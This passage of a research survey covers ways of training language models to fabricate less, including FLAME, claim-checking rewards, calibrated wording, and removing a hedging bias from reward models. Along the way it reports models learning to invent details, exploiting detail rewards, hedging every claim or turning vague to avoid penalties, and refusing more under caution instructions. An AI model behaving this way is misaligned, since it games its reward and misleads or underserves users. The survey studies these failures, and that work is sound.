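Biographies are a favourable case because accuracy is nearly all that matters in them. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce errors in a general assistant built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. They started with ordinary preference training in which the model itself, rather than people, rated helpfulness.

The researchers also added a factuality judge, which retrieved documents and calculated the share of supported claims in each answer. For requests that called for facts, they sampled four answers and used the most accurate as the preferred answer and the least accurate as the rejected one. They dropped pairs whose answers differed greatly in helpfulness. In the table, the claims are averages per biography. The win rate is how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's replies to 805 varied requests over those of the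 model with ordinary preference training.

| Training | Right claims | Wrong claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 21.1 | 26.8 | 27.1% |
| Ordinary preference training | 24.6 | 35.0 | 50.0% |
| Factuality preferences only | 19.8 | 23.9 | 40.8% |
| FLAME | 25.9 | 28.5 | 51.2% |

Ordinary preference training made answers more helpful, but it also increased the average length of biographies by 22% and added eight wrong claims to each. Training on factuality alone removed errors, but it also removed correct claims and made answers less helpful. FLAME kept the helpfulness and avoided most of the extra errors. Its biographies of little-known people became shorter and less detailed, which is a reasonable trade-off.

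Preference training still added errors under FLAME. FLAME's own starting model, trained on different examples, averaged 19.5 wrong claims per biography. The preference stage raised this to 28.5 while adding six correct claims. The share of correct claims fell slightly in biographies but rose on the other two sets of factual requests.

A pilot study in the same paper suggests that accurate feedback can encourage fabrication. The researchers gave a smaller Llama 2 access to retrieved documents, which raised the share of correct claims in its biographies from 39% to 55%. They then trained the model, without the documents, to prefer these biographies to those it had written without them, and its accuracy fell to 24%. When they instead trained it to prefer the more accurate of its own unaided biographies, its accuracy rose to 42%.

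Lin and colleagues think the retrieved biographies contained facts the model hadn't learned, so it learned to state unfamiliar details whether or not it had any basis for them. If they are right, developers should be careful about training on answers that expert raters have corrected or rewritten. A rater improves an answer by replacing a vague sentence about a real bookshop with its founding year and owner's name, but a model that has never encountered those details may learn to supply a year and a name for every bookshop.

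The judge's own errors also mattered. Sentences such as "Of course" need no fact-checking, so the researchers tried having a model filter them out before calculating the factuality score. In the version they tested, wrong claims rose from 30.3 to 36.8 per biography, probably because the filter also mistakenly removed sentences that needed checking.

### Rewarding detail as well as accuracy

A reward based on the share of right claims can favour an answer that says almost nothing. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) therefore adds two terms. If VeriScore, the search-based checker, finds T claims in an answer and supports F of them, the reward is

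F / (T + 1) + a × log(1 + F) + b × (1 if the answer beats a reference answer, otherwise 0)

A language model decides whether the answer beats the reference, and the developer chooses the weights a and b. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses this reward for comparison, explains that the terms for detail and relevance prevent overly short answers.

The weight on detail, a, has to be small. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, eight of them supported, and a longer version adds ten more, of which only five are supported. The first term falls from 0.73 to 0.62, while the logarithm rises from 2.20 to 2.64. If neither version has an advantage over the reference answer, the longer one gets a higher reward whenever a exceeds about 0.245.

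*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes a reward that is easier to control. The model attaches a confidence to each claim, and each claim gets 1 point if it is right, minus a fixed penalty ε whether it is right or wrong. With a perfect checker, adding a claim raises the expected reward if its chance of being right is above ε. The training applies this reward only to the words of the claims, not the confidence figures, so that it doesn't undo an earlier stage that taught the model to state its confidence accurately.

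With an imperfect checker, adding a claim pays if

p > (d + ε − 1) / (d − f)

provided that d is larger than f. Suppose ε is one half. Raters who catch 21% of false claims and raise no false alarms would make every claim worth adding, including Margaret Lau's invented survey of Storyhouse's customers. VeriScore errs in the other direction. The check by Amatya and colleagues implies that it catches about 96% of false claims but rejects about 27% of true ones, which would raise the threshold to about 67%. A model trained on its verdicts would learn to leave out many claims that are more likely true than false. Since VeriScore rejects whatever its searches fail to support, the missing claims would mostly be obscure ones.

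Counting claims also doesn't measure whether they are the ones the user needed. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) makes this objection to claim-checking in general and replaces the general reward for detail with a list of key points for each question. A biography that omits its subject's profession would then lose points even if every sentence in it is true. But somebody or something has to write the list, and the model would be rewarded for repeating any mistaken key point.

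*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses a checklist, but ties the reward to verified knowledge that the original model could already express. A second model scores the truthfulness of the claims, so training needs no searches. This should avoid the problem in Lin and colleagues' pilot study, but it would teach the model nothing new.

Verdicts on single claims can be wasted if training then treats the answer as a whole. Ordinary DPO makes all ten sentences of a preferred biography more likely, even if one of them is invented. *Mask-DPO* (2025) uses a hallucination detector to label each sentence, and the model learns only from the true sentences of the preferred answer and the false sentences of the rejected one. If the detector misses an invented sentence in the preferred answer, training still makes that sentence more likely.

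### Scoring an answer by what readers predict

Each of these rewards is meant to remove false claims. A model can also keep a doubtful claim and state how doubtful it is. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, define a model's long answers as well calibrated if people who read them make well-calibrated predictions about related questions. Training can then measure the calibration of those predictions, without a verdict on every sentence.

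They trained Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters in two stages:

1. The model wrote many paragraphs on the same topic. Another language model merged them into one, with confidence statements that reflected how often each claim had appeared. Llama 2 then learned to write such paragraphs itself.
2. For each trivia question, the model wrote a paragraph on the topic. A simulated reader, made from two more language models, listed the possible answers in the paragraph and gave each a probability. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer.

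If the paragraph leads the reader to put 60% on the correct answer, the reward is −0.51. If the reader puts only 5% on it because the paragraph confidently names a different answer, the reward is −3.0. The logarithm is a proper scoring rule, so the model does best when its wording leads the reader to accurate probabilities. The correct answers came from the answer key of TriviaQA, a public collection of trivia questions.

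For comparison, the researchers trained a second copy of Llama 2 with a reward only for paragraphs that gave the right answer. Readers of the calibrated model's paragraphs were about as accurate as readers of this second model's, or more so, and had much lower calibration error. This was true of human and simulated readers on TriviaQA, and of simulated readers on science and biomedical questions that the training hadn't covered. GPT-4 was far more accurate than the calibrated model but had a similar calibration error.

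Readers had instructions to ignore what they already knew, so the results apply to people who depend entirely on the model. Readers may do better if they know something about the subject, or worse if they skim past "I estimate with 50% confidence".

Band and colleagues also asked their model for biographies of 500 people, a task it had never trained on, and used Claude 2 to check the claims against Wikipedia. Their model was more accurate and better calibrated than the model rewarded only for right answers. Even the version that had completed only the first stage of training was more accurate, which surprised the researchers. They attribute this to a larger share of claims that were true but less precise.

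Their example is a biography of Rory Byrne, a racing car designer. The model that was rewarded for right answers gave years, teams and job titles without any sign of doubt. The calibrated model gave a 75% chance that he had been chief designer for teams such as Ferrari and McLaren, and used the word "certain" only for the claim that he had a profound impact on Formula 1 cars. A user learns less from the second biography about whom Byrne worked for, but can see which details to check.

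### Taking the tone out of a reward model

Linguistic calibration needs questions with known answers. For ordinary requests, developers still depend on reward models trained on people's preferences, and they can try to remove the biases those models learned. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, most of them among the best available, on questions with answer keys. They began some of the answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

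A good reward model should rank a direct right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. All five reward models scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. When the right answer was hedged and the wrong one was direct, the models' accuracy at ranking the right answer higher fell by an average of 22.6%.

The repair needs no retraining. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and calculates the score from that. The researchers averaged the hidden states of hedged answers and those of direct answers, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging. They then subtracted the part of every hidden state that lies along this direction:

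adjusted state = h − (u · h) × u

where h is the hidden state and u is the hedging direction, scaled to length 1. In two dimensions, if h is (3, 4) and u is (0, 1), the adjusted state is (3, 0). The score can then no longer depend on the second number.

After this adjustment, all five reward models more often preferred hedged wrong answers to direct wrong ones, and they recognised hedged right answers more often. They also began to prefer direct wording when they could tell the right answer from the wrong one without any hedges, and hedged wording when they couldn't. Their overall accuracy on a general test of reward models did not fall significantly.

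Fein and colleagues found that efforts to correct a similar bias may have gone too far. Older reward models favoured long answers, so developers chose training data to remove that preference, and several newer models now penalize length. On school maths problems, these newer models were more likely to choose a wrong answer of about 180 words over a right one when the right one was about 480 words long. The same subtraction reduced both the preference for long answers and the penalty on them. It worked poorly for the tendency to agree with the user, which doesn't seem to lie along a single direction.

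Leng and colleagues repaired a reward model by retraining it. With the repaired model, Llama 3's calibration error on school maths problems was 6.4 points lower than with ordinary training, and its accuracy was 2.7 points higher. The retrained model still inherits the raters' mistakes about facts. Subtracting a hedging direction doesn't require anyone to judge which answers are true, but it also doesn't add that information to the reward model. If the training data didn't include the facts about Storyhouse, the adjusted model would stop favouring the description for its tone but could still favour it for its detail. Fein and colleagues also studied how reward models choose between answers, so their results don't show how much less a model trained on the adjusted scores would invent.

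### Hedging everything

Once hedging no longer loses points, a model may hedge every claim. This is a failure even if the model is well calibrated. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and gives 70% confidence for every answer. Its calibration error is zero, but its confidence doesn't help the reader decide which answers to check. A second model also answers 70 correctly. It gives 90% confidence on 50 questions and gets 45 of them right, and gives 50% confidence on the other 50 and gets 25 right. Its calibration error is also zero, but the reader can tell which 50 answers most need checking.

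The logarithmic reward separates the two models, averaging −0.61 for the first and −0.51 for the second when a reader takes their stated figures at face value. Band and colleagues also checked that their model's confidence covered a wide range instead of settling near its average accuracy. A reward for cautious wording alone doesn't discourage uniform hedging. If "I'm not sure" earns points whatever follows it, the model does best by adding it to every sentence, and readers will soon learn to ignore it.

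An instruction to be cautious can have a similar effect. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, cautious answers had a lower error rate, but the models also refused more requests and claimed less. A model that knew more would not have needed to withhold so many answers to reach that rate.

A model can also avoid errors by making vague claims, which are harder to notice than hedges because each one is true. A test that measures only the share of correct claims gives "a profound impact" as much credit as a correct date. To detect this, a developer has to count how many specific questions a response answers, as well as how many of its claims are false.

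### Fabrication and tone before and after training

Testing whether feedback reduces fabrication without making a model sound surer requires measuring fabrication and assertiveness in the same model before and after training. No published study appears to have done this for invented details in long answers. Tian and colleagues counted false claims before and after training but didn't measure assertiveness. Leng and colleagues compared accuracy and stated confidence, mostly on multiple-choice and other short questions. Band and colleagues come closest. After each stage of training, they measured the accuracy of claims and how well the confidence of the wording matched it, and both improved in the second stage. But they report calibration, which can improve whether a model becomes more or less assertive overall.

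*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) follows openly documented versions of Mistral and Llama from the original model through imitation of written examples, DPO and reinforcement learning with automatic checks. The number of confident hallucinations grew by up to 13.7 times. Confidence here means the probability the model assigns to its own words, which readers never see. Training that sharpens these probabilities moves existing errors into the confident group, so the count could grow without any increase in total errors. The result is a reason to worry about tone, but it does not measure tone.

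The missing study would not be expensive. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* describes a way to score assertiveness automatically. Three expert coders and eleven others rated 800 texts, including newspaper comments, online arguments and scientific writing, and a language model trained on the ratings had less than half the squared error of earlier methods. A researcher would first need to confirm that this model works on biographies. Tian and colleagues' test set had 59 people. Having people check two biographies of each, one generated before training and one after, would cost less than $500 at the roughly $4 per biography that Min and colleagues paid.
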